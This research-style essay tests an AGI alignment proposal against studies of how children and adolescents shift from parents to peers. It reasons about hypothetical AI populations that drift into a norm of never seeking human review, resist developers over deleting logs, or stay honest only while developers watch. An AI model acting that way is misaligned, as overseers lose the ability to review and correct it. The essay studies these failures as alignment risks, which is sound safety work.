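In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) argues against the view that humans are born with mental machinery specialised for norms. She thinks young children learn to comply through ordinary reinforcement, as when a child gives away a toy and gets a hug. Later, adults and other children tell them what people ought to do, and from this they build the capacity to reason about rules. Heyes calls that capacity a "cognitive gadget", meaning a way of thinking that people acquire through culture, as they do reading.

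Her account of early enforcement doesn't require a desire for approval. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike what is unexpected. A child who sees someone behave in an unfamiliar way therefore feels bad and becomes less friendly, which punishes the other person even though the child doesn't intend it. This account would also answer the objection to Byrnes, since enforcement could start before anyone knew what it signalled.

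Heyes supports this with evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study she cites, children aged 4 to 13 were told that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, saying things like "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they thought it was. The adult result is a correlation, and people may also overestimate how common their own vices are, but the children had been told only what was usual.

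The two accounts overlap. Heyes accepts that humans inherit an unusual sensitivity to social rewards, and Byrnes doesn't posit machinery dedicated to norms. Some of her evidence also fits his account. People in laboratory games often pay to punish a stranger who has cheated someone else, but outside the laboratory they seldom do so when no one is watching. Heyes suggests that players in the games partly want to please or impress the experimenter. If so, AI agents with Approval Reward might be eager to enforce norms, because their peers could read everything they did.

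For AIs, the accounts differ most over whether an agent would adopt norms because they are common. In Byrnes's theory, an AGI could work among thousands of unimpressive agents without adopting their norms. On Heyes's account, those norms would come to seem right to the AGI simply because most of the behaviour around it came from AIs. Leaving out Approval Reward would not prevent this, and developers would have to keep good conduct common and explain the reasons for it. Heyes also cites work in which adults learned new norms from robot players, so those who model the behaviour need not be human.

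The familiarity mechanism might not carry over to an AGI. It depends on surprise being unpleasant and on animals' tendency to turn aggressive when uncomfortable. The AGI that Byrnes would like to build hates being confused, so it might dislike behaviour it could not predict. But it might respond by asking the other agent for an explanation, and its reward function would not have to make it hostile.

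### Drift and foresight

Norms that arise in these ways can keep changing. In the debate that Byrnes stages in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the pessimist imagines an AGI that wants to maximise pleasure but also takes pride in respecting society's norms. It never breaks a norm, but it gradually shifts the norms until they permit what it wanted. The pessimist adds that the AGI need not plan this, since human culture has drifted a long way through people following local incentives, with hardly anyone thinking ahead.

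The optimist answers that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, which makes it "more of a random walk". A single superintelligent AI that dominated the world could see where its behaviour was leading. If it took pride in respecting human judgment, it would notice that it was slowly changing that judgment, and would object to doing so. Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible but not inevitable. He would rather let an AGI's values develop than lock them in, partly because he expects it to use foresight to preserve the values it cares about.

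This answer works only for a single AI, the case Byrnes mostly has in mind. A population of AIs has no one in charge either. Each agent might foresee the drift and dislike it, but an agent that kept to the old norm alone would lose its peers' approval and barely slow the change. Copies of one model might resist the drift better than people do, since they would share the same values and could all decide to object at once. Agents from several companies, trained on different values, would find it harder to agree on what to preserve.

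The pessimist in Byrnes's debate concedes that Approval Reward can produce cooperation among parties of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another. A population of AI peers could therefore keep its sense of shame where a single dominant AI might lose it. But the peers would shame one another for breaking the population's norms, which might no longer be the developers'.

### A simple averaging model

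The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, and Byrnes proposes nothing like it. Let x be the population's norm about human review, on a scale where 0 means that agents seek review exactly as often as the developers want and 1 means that they never seek it. Negative values mean that they seek it more often than the developers ask. In each round, the agents adopt a weighted average of the developers' norm and their own current norm, and something also pulls them slightly away:

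x(t+1) = wD + (1 − w)x(t) + b

D is the developers' norm, which is 0 here. The developers' weight, w, lies between 0 and 1, and b is a small constant pull. Subtracting D from both sides gives a rule for the gap g = x − D:

g(t+1) = (1 − w)g(t) + b

The gap, g, stops changing when the developers' correction, wg, equals the pull, b, so it settles at b/w. Without the pull, the gap shrinks by the fraction w each round, toward zero.

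| Developers' weight (w) | Resting gap if b = 0.01 | Rounds for a gap to halve if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 7 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | about 69 |

A small weight is therefore harmless or disastrous depending on whether there is a pull. With w = 0.01 and no pull, the gap always closes in the developers' favor eventually. Half of it is gone in little over an hour if a round takes a minute, or in 16 months if a round takes a week. With a pull of only 0.01, the same weight leaves a population that never seeks human review.

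Developers who checked early would have trouble telling a safe population from an unsafe one. If both start with no gap, the population with w = 0.5 and the one with w = 0.01 each have a gap of 0.01 after one round. After two rounds, the gaps are 0.015 and about 0.02. After ten rounds, the first gap has almost stopped growing at 0.02, while the second has reached about 0.1 and is still growing.

Random drift is much less dangerous than a steady pull. If b is replaced each round by a random push that is typically 0.01 in size and equally likely to go either way, then with w = 0.01 the norm fluctuates around the developers' norm, typically about 0.07 away from it. The norm follows a true random walk only if the developers have no weight, and even then it takes about 10,000 rounds to reach a typical distance of 1.0. In this respect, Byrnes's comparison of culture to a random walk describes the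 milder version of the worry.

The right value of w is unclear. In the invented workplace where developers made 200 judgments a day and AI peers made 144,000, weighting every judgment equally would give w ≈ 0.0014 and a resting gap of about 7, far beyond the end of the scale. In the worked example where developers supplied 25 of the AGI's 150 units of daily reward, setting w to their share of reward would give w ≈ 0.17 and a gap of 0.06. If agents give much more weight to approval from important people, as Byrnes supposes, w could be higher still.

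### What could pull the norm away

Convenience is the most obvious reason agents might develop a norm of skipping human review. Waiting for a reviewer slows an agent down, so each agent has a small incentive to ask less often than its peers do. Even if no agent wants to skip reviews, agents that skip them will become more common if operators make more copies of the agents that finish fastest.

Competition for status could also steadily shift the agents' norms. Byrnes points out that the first person to wear a new fashion hopes that friends will admire it, even though no existing norm calls for it. If agents admired independence, each could impress the others by needing slightly less supervision than usual, and the usual amount would fall. The AGI in the pessimist's story would also shift norms towards what it already wants.

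If Heyes is right that people treat what is common as what is right, ordinary mistakes might be enough to weaken a norm of human review, even if no agent has any reason to avoid it. Suppose agents intend to follow the norm but miss one review in a hundred because of a technical fault. Their peers see slightly less review than the norm requires and take that as the new norm. The next faults then lower it again.

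The agents might equally come to want more review than the developers did, if skipped reviews regularly led to failures that the agents themselves had to repair.

### What the model leaves out

A small average gap can hide a subgroup of agents with a much larger one. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents give the developers a weight of 0.5 and settle at a gap of 0.02, while the other ten never hear from the developers and stop seeking review. The average gap is about 0.12, which looks tolerable, but ten agents are working without human review. The 90 might start to copy the ten, especially if the ten had high status. Status could also work in the developers' favour, if the agents that others admired most still cared what the developers thought.

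The model also keeps w constant, although agents that have moved away from the developers' norm may come to see the developers as out of touch and give their approval less weight. If the weight falls linearly from w₀ when there is no gap to zero at a gap of 1, then w = w₀(1 − g), and the gap can settle only where w₀g(1 − g) = b. Since g(1 − g) is never more than 0.25, no such point exists if w₀ is below 4b, which is 0.04 when b is 0.01. With that value of b, the gap would settle at 0.33 if the weight stayed at 0.03, but if the weight starts at 0.03 and shrinks in this way, the gap grows until the developers have no influence.

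## Experiments and surveys on parents and peers in adolescence

Teenagers are the closest thing to a test case for reorientation. On Byrnes's account they have Approval Reward, they grew up under adults who controlled most of what happened to them, and within a few years they spend much more of their time with people like themselves. Psychologists have studied what follows since the 1960s, with questionnaires, laboratory tasks and brain scans. For the comparison with an AGI, why teenagers turn away from their parents matters more than how far they do. An AGI could learn to make the same change if teenagers learn it from new company and new stakes, but if puberty causes it, an AGI would not go through it unless programmers wrote something similar into its code.

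### Conformity to parents and peers

The oldest method is to describe a dilemma, such as friends wanting to sneak into a cinema, and ask young people whether they would go along and how sure they are. Thomas Berndt gave such dilemmas to American pupils aged about 8 to 18 for *Developmental changes in conformity to peers and parents* (1979). Their willingness to go along with peers rose into early adolescence and then fell, while willingness to go along with parents fell throughout. Gavin and Furman (1989), summing up Berndt's study and later ones, describe the same rise, followed by a slow decline as ties to the peer group loosen.

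In the first half of adolescence, loyalty to parents falls as loyalty to peers rises, which is consistent with a simple transfer from one to the other. By the end of school both are falling, and older teenagers seem to be growing less dependent on anyone's opinion.

In *Developmental Trends in Reaction to Social Pressure from Adults Versus Peers* (1979), Swedish children in four school grades, with average ages from about 11 to 14, took the Moral Dilemmas Test. Conformity to adult values fell with age and conformity to peers rose, almost linearly. But the test sets what friends urge against what adults approve of, so every answer for one side counts against the other. A girl who valued her parents as much as ever but had come to value her friends more would get the same score as one who had stopped caring about her parents. The children were also too young to show whether the trend later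 reversed.

In questionnaires like these, pupils report what they think they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. They report less peer pressure to misbehave than to join in socially, and they are less willing to follow their peers into misconduct. Peers therefore seem to influence whom teenagers spend time with more easily than what teenagers are prepared to do.

### Whose ratings change a judgement

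A more direct test is to show people an opinion and see whether they change their own. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, did this with 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London, aged 8 to 59. Each visitor rated how risky an everyday act was, such as crossing a street while texting, from 0 to 10. The visitor then saw a rating attributed to a group of teenagers or a group of adults for two seconds, and rated the act again. A computer had generated the group ratings at random. Every visitor saw ratings attributed to teenagers for six acts and to adults for another six.

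All age groups moved their ratings towards the one they saw, and younger visitors moved theirs further. Children aged 8 to 11 moved 33% of the distance to it on average, and adults over 25 moved 7%. Only the 12- to 14-year-olds moved further towards ratings from teenagers than towards ratings from adults. The table below splits each age group's average by the source of the rating. The figures combine coefficients that Knoll and colleagues report to two decimal places, so rounding could put the gap between the columns off by up to two percentage points.

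| Age of visitor | Movement towards adults' rating | Movement towards teenagers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 36% | 30% |
| 12–14 | 25% | 29% |
| 15–18 | 19% | 17% |
| 19–25 | 14% | 10% |
| 26–59 | 8% | 6% |

The reversal at 12 to 14 is only about four percentage points, so adults influenced this age group almost as much as teenagers did. A 13-year-old who rated an act 4 and then saw that others rated it 8 would move to about 5.0 if the others were adults and 5.2 if they were teenagers.

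Teenagers also had no more influence on the 12- to 14-year-olds than on the younger children, while adults had considerably less, so the reversal came from adults losing influence. Each row contains different people, though, so the data don't show whether individual children changed this way as they grew up.

Knoll and colleagues speculate that young adolescents wanted their own age group to accept them. But the supposed raters were strangers whom the visitors never expected to meet, and nobody was going to approve or disapprove of the second rating. Visitors may have treated the ratings as information about the risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Approval Reward, unless an imagined audience was enough to trigger it.

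Another possible explanation is that people follow those they see as their own kind. For visitors over 18, the adults were their own age group, and the researchers told them so. Following one's own kind would explain the results at 12 to 14 and in adulthood, but not the lack of a clear preference at 15 to 18. Children could not do so because the researchers showed no ratings from children. For an AGI, this explanation would be less reassuring than an adolescent phase, because its developers would never become its own kind.

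The original result has not replicated well. Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, repeated the experiment with 590 new visitors. The 12- to 14-year-olds again leaned towards teenagers' ratings, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.5). They still differed from young adults, who clearly preferred adults' ratings. This time, children aged 8 to 11 differed from young adults in the same way. The researchers speculate that these children might have spent more time around teenagers than the children in the first study, perhaps because more of them had older siblings.

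When a group considered an act riskier than the participant had, children raised their rating by 0.46 points more if the group was teenagers than if it was adults. For 12- to 14-year-olds the difference was 0.35 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the group's rating was lower than their own, neither age group clearly favored teenagers or adults. Knoll and colleagues think that children expect teenagers to be reckless and so take notice when they are cautious, which would mean that surprise explains some of the apparent loyalty to peers.

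Knoll, Gaule and colleagues (2020), in *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development*, gave a longer version of the task to 18 girls aged 12 to 14 and 18 women aged 23 to 29 in a brain scanner. When a group's rating clearly conflicted with their own, the girls changed their ratings more than the women did. But both the girls and the women moved further towards adults' ratings than towards teenagers', which for the girls was the opposite of the 2015 result for their age. The study was much smaller and included no boys, so it does not refute the 2015 result. Together, the three experiments are poor evidence that teenagers' opinions outweigh adults' at any age, but much better evidence that young people change their minds more easily, whoever disagrees with them.

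### Responses to the mother's voice

Abrams, Mistry and colleagues (2022), in *A Neurodevelopmental Shift in Reward Circuitry from Mother's to Nonfamilial Voices*, looked for the shift in the brain. They scanned 24 children aged 7 to 12 and 22 adolescents aged 13 to 16 while playing them nonsense words such as "teebudieshawlt", each just under a second long. The speaker was either the participant's mother or one of two women the participant didn't know. To keep participants listening, the researchers asked them to press a button whenever they heard a cat meow.

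The preference changed with age in two regions: the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps judge the value of social contact. Both responded more strongly to the mother's voice in younger children and to the unfamiliar voices in older adolescents. The lines the researchers fitted to the data cross at 13.8 years for the first region and 13.5 for the second. When Stanford Medicine (2022) announced the result, it told parents that from about age 13, mothers' voices are no longer uniquely rewarding to their children's brains.

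The unfamiliar women, however, were mothers themselves rather than peers, so the study shows a growing response to strangers but leaves open whether teenagers respond more to other teenagers. Each participant's mother was also the only speaker who was familiar and the only one who was family, and Abrams and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences mattered. Other research has found that adolescents' reward systems are especially sensitive to novelty, which any unfamiliar voice would have.

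The mother's voice kept its effect. Participants identified it correctly 97.7% of the time, and adolescents were as accurate as children. In the nucleus accumbens, the response to unfamiliar voices, measured relative to household noises such as a dishwasher, grew with age. The response to the mother's voice showed no such increase there, but the researchers report no decline either. In several other regions, including those that process voices, the response to both kinds of voice grew with age. On average across all 46 participants, the mother's voice produced stronger responses than unfamiliar voices across much of the brain, including parts of the reward system.

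The trend is probably real. When the researchers used brain activity in some participants to predict the ages of others, predicted and actual ages correlated at 0.34 or higher in every region they had identified. A correlation of that size leaves a lot of variation between individuals, so the crossing point near 13.5 is an average, not an age at which a typical child switches. A teenager's response to one second of nonsense is at most evidence of whose company she finds rewarding, and it shows little about whose norms she will adopt or whose disapproval would restrain her.

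### Parents and peers in the same task

*Neural mechanisms of social influence in adolescence* (Welborn et al., 2016) reports a brain-scanning study of how parents and peers influenced the same 19 adolescents, aged 16 to 18. Both kinds of influence activated regions that people use to think about what others are thinking, and the researchers suggest that the brain handles the two through common networks. This result fits Byrnes's theory, which has a single circuit for everyone's approval, but it would also fit most other theories, since considering anyone's opinion involves thinking about their mind.

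The behaviour of these adolescents is more informative because, by age 16 to 18, a complete transfer to peers should have left their parents with little influence. Yet Kwon, Do and colleagues (2020) cite the study as evidence that parents can outweigh peers in shaping attitudes. They contrast it with the 2015 museum experiment, in which peers seemed to have the greater influence on young adolescents' view of risk. They also mention research suggesting that parents can protect teenagers from the influence of risky friends.

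*Neural sensitivity to conflicting attitudes supports greater conformity* (Do, McCormick and Telzer, 2020) studied early adolescence, when the turn towards peers should be most visible. Participants learned that a peer, or both a peer and a parent, held an attitude that conflicted with their own. According to Do's 2019 description of the brain maps, they then chose between the peer's attitude and the parent's. They conformed more to positive influence than to negative influence, so conformity depended on what the other person thought and not only on whether that person was a parent or a peer.

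Young people do not appear to have a fixed ranking of whose approval counts for more. The same teenager may follow a friend on one matter and a parent on another, and may follow either one more readily towards something she already considers good. This matters for the question about an AGI because it is usually put as whose approval counts for more, which suggests a fixed ranking with either developers or AI peers at the top.

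### Whether peers replace parents or join them

Some researchers expect peers to replace parents. Abrams and colleagues discuss a model by Nelson, Jarcho and Guyer in which each stage of life has a main social target, such as caregivers in infancy and peers in adolescence. As a new target takes over, people become less motivated to engage with the old one. Abrams and colleagues regard their results as consistent with this model, but the results would also be consistent with a growing interest in strangers and no loss of interest in the mother.

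Parents remain quite important in adolescents' everyday lives. *Win for your kin*, an imaging study of mothers watching their adolescent children receive rewards, notes as background that adolescents spend more time with peers but still depend on their parents. It also cites many studies in which adolescents did better when they gained independence while remaining attached to their parents. *Developmental changes in the neural responses*, a study of how children's brains respond to their mother's smiling face through puberty, notes that the risk of later emotional and behavioural problems rises when the relationship with the mother deteriorates during these years.

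Parents also keep authority over particular subjects. Knoll and colleagues note that adolescents rely on their parents' advice especially for decisions that affect their future. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Judith Smetana has interviewed teenagers and parents about which rules parents have a right to make. Teenagers generally accept rules about hurting other people and about conventions such as manners, and they largely accept rules about safety. They reject rules about what they regard as their own business, such as clothes, music and how they spend their free time. As they get older, they count more things as their own business, and much of the conflict at home is about which things those are.

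A teenager in Smetana's interviews could spend every evening with friends, dress as they do and still think her parents entitled to forbid her to drive drunk. Her friends would have replaced her parents as the influence on her clothes, but on moral questions their influence would only be added to her parents'. If an AGI divided up its work in the same way, AI peers might determine how it writes code while its developers kept their authority over whether it may delete a log. But the AGI would have to see deleting the log as a question of safety. If it came to regard its logs as its own business, it would resist its developers on the matters they most needed to control.

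Parents' influence looks weaker in the evidence on self-image. Knoll and colleagues cite a study in which peers' opinions had more influence on self-worth at ages 13 to 17 than at 10 to 12. Dumontheil, Wolf and Blakemore (2016), in *Audience effects on the neural correlates of relational reasoning in adolescence*, mention that fear of punishment by parents declines over these years while fear of social judgement increases. Byrnes expects pride and shame to keep people to a norm when nobody is watching, so a change in whose judgement causes those feelings could matter more than a change in whom a teenager spends time with. These studies do not show that parents' opinions cease to count, however, because a teenager can become more ashamed in front of friends without becoming less ashamed in front of her mother.

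Peers seem to become an additional influence on teenagers more than a replacement for parents. Parents lose their near-monopoly on teenagers' time and much of their say over personal taste, but most of the evidence suggests that they keep substantial influence over values and serious decisions. Studies have hardly tested whether parents' disapproval alone still restrains a teenager, because parents, like an AGI's developers, can usually punish as well as disapprove.

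### Strict parents and peer-oriented children

Families differ in how strongly their children turn to peers. For *Perceived parent-child relationships and early adolescents' orientation toward peers* (1993), Andrew Fuligni and Jacquelynne Eccles surveyed 1,771 American pupils in sixth grade and again in seventh, when they were about 12 and 13. They asked how strict the pupils thought their parents were and how much say they had in decisions at home. They also measured how much the pupils went to friends for advice, and what they called extreme peer orientation, a willingness to let schoolwork slip or break parents' rules to be popular or keep friends.

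Pupils who thought their parents were strict and not becoming less so were higher in extreme peer orientation. So were pupils who had little say in decisions and gained no more as they got older, and they also sought more advice from friends.

Asking a friend for advice adds a source of opinion without reducing the parents' influence, but breaking the parents' rules to please the friend does reduce it. The survey therefore suggests that friends replace parents more often in families with a particular kind of relationship between parent and child. A survey cannot show that the relationship causes the replacement. Parents might tighten the rules because their daughter already cares only about her friends. The pupils also reported on both their parents and themselves, so a pupil who resented his parents might describe them as stricter than they were. Surveying everyone twice helps to show what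 came first, but it does not rule out a third cause, such as a difficult temperament that both strained the relationship and drew the pupil to wilder friends.

Byrnes's friend–enemy parameter would offer a causal explanation, because parents who refused many requests would seem less like friends, and pleasing them would become less rewarding. Fuligni and Eccles's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that pupils who cannot discuss decisions at home turn to friends because they have nobody else to talk to.

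### Influence or choice of friends

The same problem affects research on peer influence in general. Teenagers who smoke usually have friends who smoke. In research from Hong Kong cited by Knoll and colleagues, having friends who smoked or drank was the best predictor of whether adolescents did so. But teenagers choose their friends, and those who want to smoke may look for others who already do. If an AGI could choose which AIs it worked with, there would be the same question of whether its peers had changed it or it had picked peers that approved of what it already wanted.

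Longitudinal studies provide somewhat better evidence. In a Californian study of young people who were 10 to 15 at the start, those who believed that their peers used cannabis were more likely to start using it over the next three years. The belief came before the behaviour, though curiosity about cannabis could have produced both. The belief may also have been wrong, since sixteen-year-olds in another study overestimated how many risks their peers took, especially popular ones. Imagined norms can therefore influence teenagers, as one would expect from Byrnes's account of imagined approval.

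Experimenters can avoid the problem of choice by deciding who is present. In a driving game, adolescents took more risks when they played with friends than when they played alone, while friends made no difference to adults aged 24 and over. Company can also affect adults, however. Dumontheil and colleagues gave a reasoning task to 19 girls aged 14 to 16 and 14 women aged 23 to 28. Both groups were less accurate on the harder problems when a peer was watching.

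An experiment in 56 middle schools in New Jersey gives better evidence about everyday conduct. Researchers randomly chose half the schools for an anti-bullying programme, in which a small number of pupils learned about the harm that bullying does and then led campaigns against it. Reports of conflict were 30% lower in these schools than in the others. Because the schools were chosen at random, the programme very likely caused the difference. The campaigns worked better where more of the pupils leading them were popular.

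The influence of popular pupils is consistent with Byrnes's view that who gives approval matters more than how often it comes. The experiment also complicates the contrast between adults and peers, since adults started the programme and pupils spread its norm. A teenager who stopped bullying because a popular classmate disapproved would have become more peer-oriented in one sense, but would also be behaving more as the adults wanted.

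### Puberty or experience

One argument that puberty causes the change is based on hormones. *Social learning across adolescence* reports that hormone levels, used to measure pubertal development, were correlated with reward-related activity in the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens. *Associations Between Adolescents' Social Re-orientation Toward Peers Over Caregivers and Neural Response* (2019) also attributes the development of motivational and social brain networks partly to changing hormones. Daniel Abrams, who led the study of voices, compares adolescents with infants and thinks each "knows" which voices to tune into. That would make the change part of a biological timetable, but his results show only the ages at which it occurs.

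*Long-Term Impacts of Post-weaning Social Isolation on Nucleus Accumbens Function* describes changes in the social behaviour of adolescent rodents that resemble those in humans and often differ between males and females. Human culture therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But rats' company also changes when they leave their mother at weaning, which may account for some of the change in behaviour.

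The case for learning rests on how much children's surroundings change at the same age. They move to larger schools, travel without adults, and find that classmates can make them popular or miserable. In Byrnes's terms, peers should evoke more arousal because more depends on what they think. One study found that time with same-sex peers is greatest at about 14, close to the age when conformity to peers is highest, and conformity then declines as ties to the group loosen. If approval comes to matter more through experience of what depends on it, time with peers and conformity should rise and fall together.

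Responses to particular people depend on experience. *Personally valued voices engage reward-motivated behaviour and brain responses* (2025) points out that first impressions of a voice give way to responses that reflect what the listener knows and feels about the speaker. Culture also has some effect. Swedish children hardly changed their answers when they expected others to see them, unlike children in most of the other countries with comparable data. A fixed biological timetable would not produce that difference, although it could still produce the general trend with age.

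These findings cannot separate the effects of puberty from those of new schools and new freedoms, because all three arrive within a few years of one another. Most of the studies compare people of different ages, who differ in all three. A good test would compare classmates of the same age at different stages of puberty, and then children at the same stage who spent time with different people. Hormone studies come close to the first comparison, but a girl who matures early also looks older, so people treat her differently, and she may respond to that treatment instead of to her hormones.

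Both causes may well operate together. Puberty could make new people or other people's judgements more rewarding in general, while experience determines whose judgements matter most. An AGI would then lack the surge in sensitivity that might make teenagers turn to their peers so quickly, but it could still learn from experience that its AI peers were friendly or that much depended on them.

The lack of puberty would not necessarily make an AGI safer. In people, conformity to peers declines later in adolescence, and Knoll and colleagues suggest that older people are less easily swayed because they have more experience and more confidence in their own judgement. If experience causes the decline, an AGI could also outgrow conformity, but if brain maturation causes it, an AGI that had learned to follow its peers might have nothing to make it stop.

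Novelty could also draw an AGI to AI peers, without a puberty-like change. If older adolescents respond to unfamiliar voices because those voices are new, an AGI with strong curiosity could be drawn to AI peers after long training with the same few developers. But it would be drawn to whoever was least predictable, so after a year among copies of itself it might find people more interesting again. Novelty would first affect whose company the AGI chose, and would affect its norms only if it came to admire those it found interesting.

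Researchers do not know how much of the human shift from parents to peers comes from a change in company alone, because almost every teenager goes through puberty and starts spending time with new people at about the same time. Separating the two effects would require studying individuals who grew up without the usual parents or without the usual peers.

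## Children and animals raised in different company

The children of immigrants often hear one language from their parents and another from their playmates. Researchers have given newborn lambs to goats to raise, and human families have raised some infant chimpanzees. In these cases, the young have carers who differ from their later companions in more than age, which makes it easier to separate the effect of frequent contact from that of an innate preference for one's own kind.

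### Harris's theory of the peer group

The American psychologist Judith Rich Harris proposed in 1995 that children learn how to behave outside the home from other children, and hardly at all from their parents. She had co-written textbooks that taught the usual view, that the family generally matters most, but abandoned it in 1994 after re-examining the evidence. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments* (2000), Harris defends her group socialisation theory against criticism from the psychologist Deborah Vandell.

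In this theory, a child sorts people into categories, such as children and adults or boys and girls, and works out which ones she belongs to. She then takes on the behaviour and attitudes of her own category. Copying her parents would serve her badly, because every society expects different behaviour from children and adults. The "group" is a category, not a circle of friends, so its members need not meet, and a child can identify with a group that rejects her.

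Harris and Byrnes would expect different things of a child whose group rejects her. The group gives her little Approval Reward, so on Byrnes's account she should gradually lose interest in its norms, unless she still finds its members impressive. On Harris's account she may keep to them anyway. An AGI that counted itself as one of the AIs could likewise adopt AI norms even if it seldom met other AIs and got no reward from their approval. Much would depend on how it categorized itself, since an AGI that worked in a team of humans and AIs might think of itself mainly as a member of the team. Harris believes the most influential teachers have roughly this effect, turning a varied class into one group with a common goal.

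Her best evidence that groups change their members comes from the Robbers Cave study, an experiment at a summer camp. The researchers chose 22 boys who were as alike as possible and divided them arbitrarily into two groups. The groups soon developed contrasting norms and became hostile to each other. The Rattlers prided themselves on toughness and the Eagles on piety. Unlike most friends, these boys had not chosen one another. But the experiment produced only one pair of groups, and their hostility may have given them special reasons to differ.

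Harris also cites a study that followed pupils through a school year. When pupils moved between cliques of high and low achievers, in either direction, their attitudes to schoolwork shifted to match the new clique. Intelligence and parents' attitudes were unlikely to change much in a year, so they probably don't explain the shift. But a pupil who was already losing interest in school might have changed cliques for that reason.

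### Languages that children made

Harris relies most on evidence from language, because genes don't affect whether a child speaks English or Japanese. When parents and peers speak differently, children keep their peers' language and accent as adults. A case from Hawaii counts against the alternative explanation that children pick up whatever the whole community speaks.

The linguist Derek Bickerton interviewed adults whose parents had moved to Hawaii from many countries around 1900. The parents' generation communicated in a pidgin, a makeshift mixture with little grammar. Their children all grew up speaking a creole, a full language in which Bickerton could hear no trace of the parents' languages or accents. The parents did not speak the creole, so the children could not have learned it from them. Bickerton concluded that the children had created it in their peer groups, although he inferred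 this from interviews held decades later.

Nicaraguan Sign Language is a more recent case, and linguists could watch it develop. Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua lived with hearing families and communicated with gestures they had made up at home. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, while the children signed to one another in the playground and on the bus. Without adult teaching, they pooled their gestures into a shared system, and younger children who arrived later made its grammar richer and more regular.

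Both cases show that a group of young learners can create an elaborate set of conventions that none of their elders planned. But the children urgently needed shared conventions because they had no adequate language in common. AI peers from one company would already share the norms their developers had trained into them. On Harris's theory, they would even pass these norms on to a newcomer. She thinks most children end up with their parents' culture because most of their playmates learned the same culture at home, and each child picks it up from the group. In her view, children in a minority, such as immigrants' children, take on their peers' culture instead. By the same reasoning, an AGI would be more likely to drop its developers' norms if it worked mainly among AIs that other companies had trained differently.

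Children may adopt their peers' language because it is useful rather than because they want approval. Adopting their peers' accent is better evidence of a social motive, since people can usually understand a foreign accent. Baron-Cohen and Staunton, whose study Harris describes, looked at autistic children and young adults in England whose mothers spoke English with a foreign accent. They found that 83% had kept their mother's accent, while their non-autistic siblings, who grew up hearing it in the same homes, had not. Baron-Cohen and Staunton concluded that the autistic children lacked the usual drive to identify with peers.

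This fits Byrnes's view that many autistic people have a weaker drive to be admired. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that autistic children spend less time with other children or listen to speech differently. If the weaker drive is the explanation, the Approval Reward that made an AGI care about its developers would also make it quicker to take up the habits of AI peers.

### Whether lessons from home carry over

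Harris regards another part of her theory as more original and better supported. She holds that children learn separately how to behave in each setting and with each person, and don't automatically carry a lesson from one to another. Immigrants' children, for example, speak one language at home and the other outside, rather than a blend of the two.

She believes that much of social behaviour works the same way. In an old series of experiments, Hartshorne and May gave children chances to lie and cheat at home, in school and on the playground, and found only low correlations between their honesty across the three settings. In a later study, children's hostile and bossy behaviour with their parents correlated at 0.19 with the same behaviour among peers, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Programmes that train parents of difficult children improve the children's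 behaviour at home but not at school. In one of the better trials, which had a control group, ratings by teachers who did not know which families had received the training did not differ between the two groups.

An AGI that learned like this could remain completely honest with its developers while following its peers' norms everywhere else. The developers would see no change, because they would see the AGI only when it was with them. On Byrnes's account, pride in being honest should prevent this. The low correlations for honesty are somewhat at odds with his account, although a single opportunity to cheat is a crude measure of a child's honesty, and crude measures correlate poorly even when the underlying trait is stable.

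Harris accepts that children in a new situation use what they have already learned, including lessons from home, and that they need repeated experience of the situation to learn something different. In one experiment, researchers told children of four and five not to cheat at a game, then left them alone with it. Children whose mothers had disciplined them in a way that suited their temperament were less likely to cheat. Harris replies that the laboratory was new to the children and resembled home, with the mother nearby and no peers present. An AGI might therefore pass a test in its first week among AI peers and fail the same test in its tenth.

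Harris reports several objections that Vandell raised to the theory. Vandell pointed out that few psychologists still think parents mould a blank slate, and that the same treatment can affect children of different temperaments differently. She held that early experience with parents affects later relationships with peers, and that friendships matter as well as group membership. She also argued that other explanations for the resemblance between parents and children don't rule out parental influence.

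Harris concedes this last point but argues that researchers should assume parents have no lasting influence until good evidence shows otherwise, just as they assume a new drug is no better than a placebo. Studies of twins and adopted children generally attribute 35% to 65% of the differences between people to genes, and no more than 10% to having grown up in the same home. If temperament determined how a child responded to a given upbringing, identical twins in one home should respond alike, yet they differ considerably as adults.

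In the interview *Children Don't Do Things Half Way* (1999), she concedes that parents may have subtle effects that researchers have failed to measure, or effects that differ at random from child to child. She also concedes that some homes may be bad enough to do permanent damage, and she calls her explanation of personality differences the most speculative part of the theory.

Harris makes a good case that correlations between parenting and children's behaviour prove little. Her case that parenting has no influence is weaker, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. The twin studies also compare homes within an ordinary range, and Harris thinks children need an early attachment to somebody to develop well. For an AGI, her distinction between genes and upbringing may matter more than the dispute about parents. She holds that learned behaviour stays in the setting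 where it was learned, while genetic influences go everywhere with the child. Developers would supply the AGI's reward function as well as its early training, and the reward function, like genes, would still apply in every conversation with its peers.

### Lambs with goats for mothers

Human children are the same species as their parents and grow into adults like them, whereas an AGI would never become human. Experiments on fostering between species are closer to the AGI's situation, since the young animal is raised by a different species while others of its own kind live elsewhere.

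The neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and his colleague John Skinner began such an experiment with sheep and goats in 1992. *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (Kendrick, 2002) explains the design. Ewes raised 18 newborn kids and nanny goats raised 21 newborn lambs, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The young animals lived in mixed flocks, so they could always socialize with adults and juveniles of their own species. Some also had a foster sibling of their own species, and others had one of their foster mother's species. For comparison, the researchers kept normally raised sheep and goats in the same mixed company.

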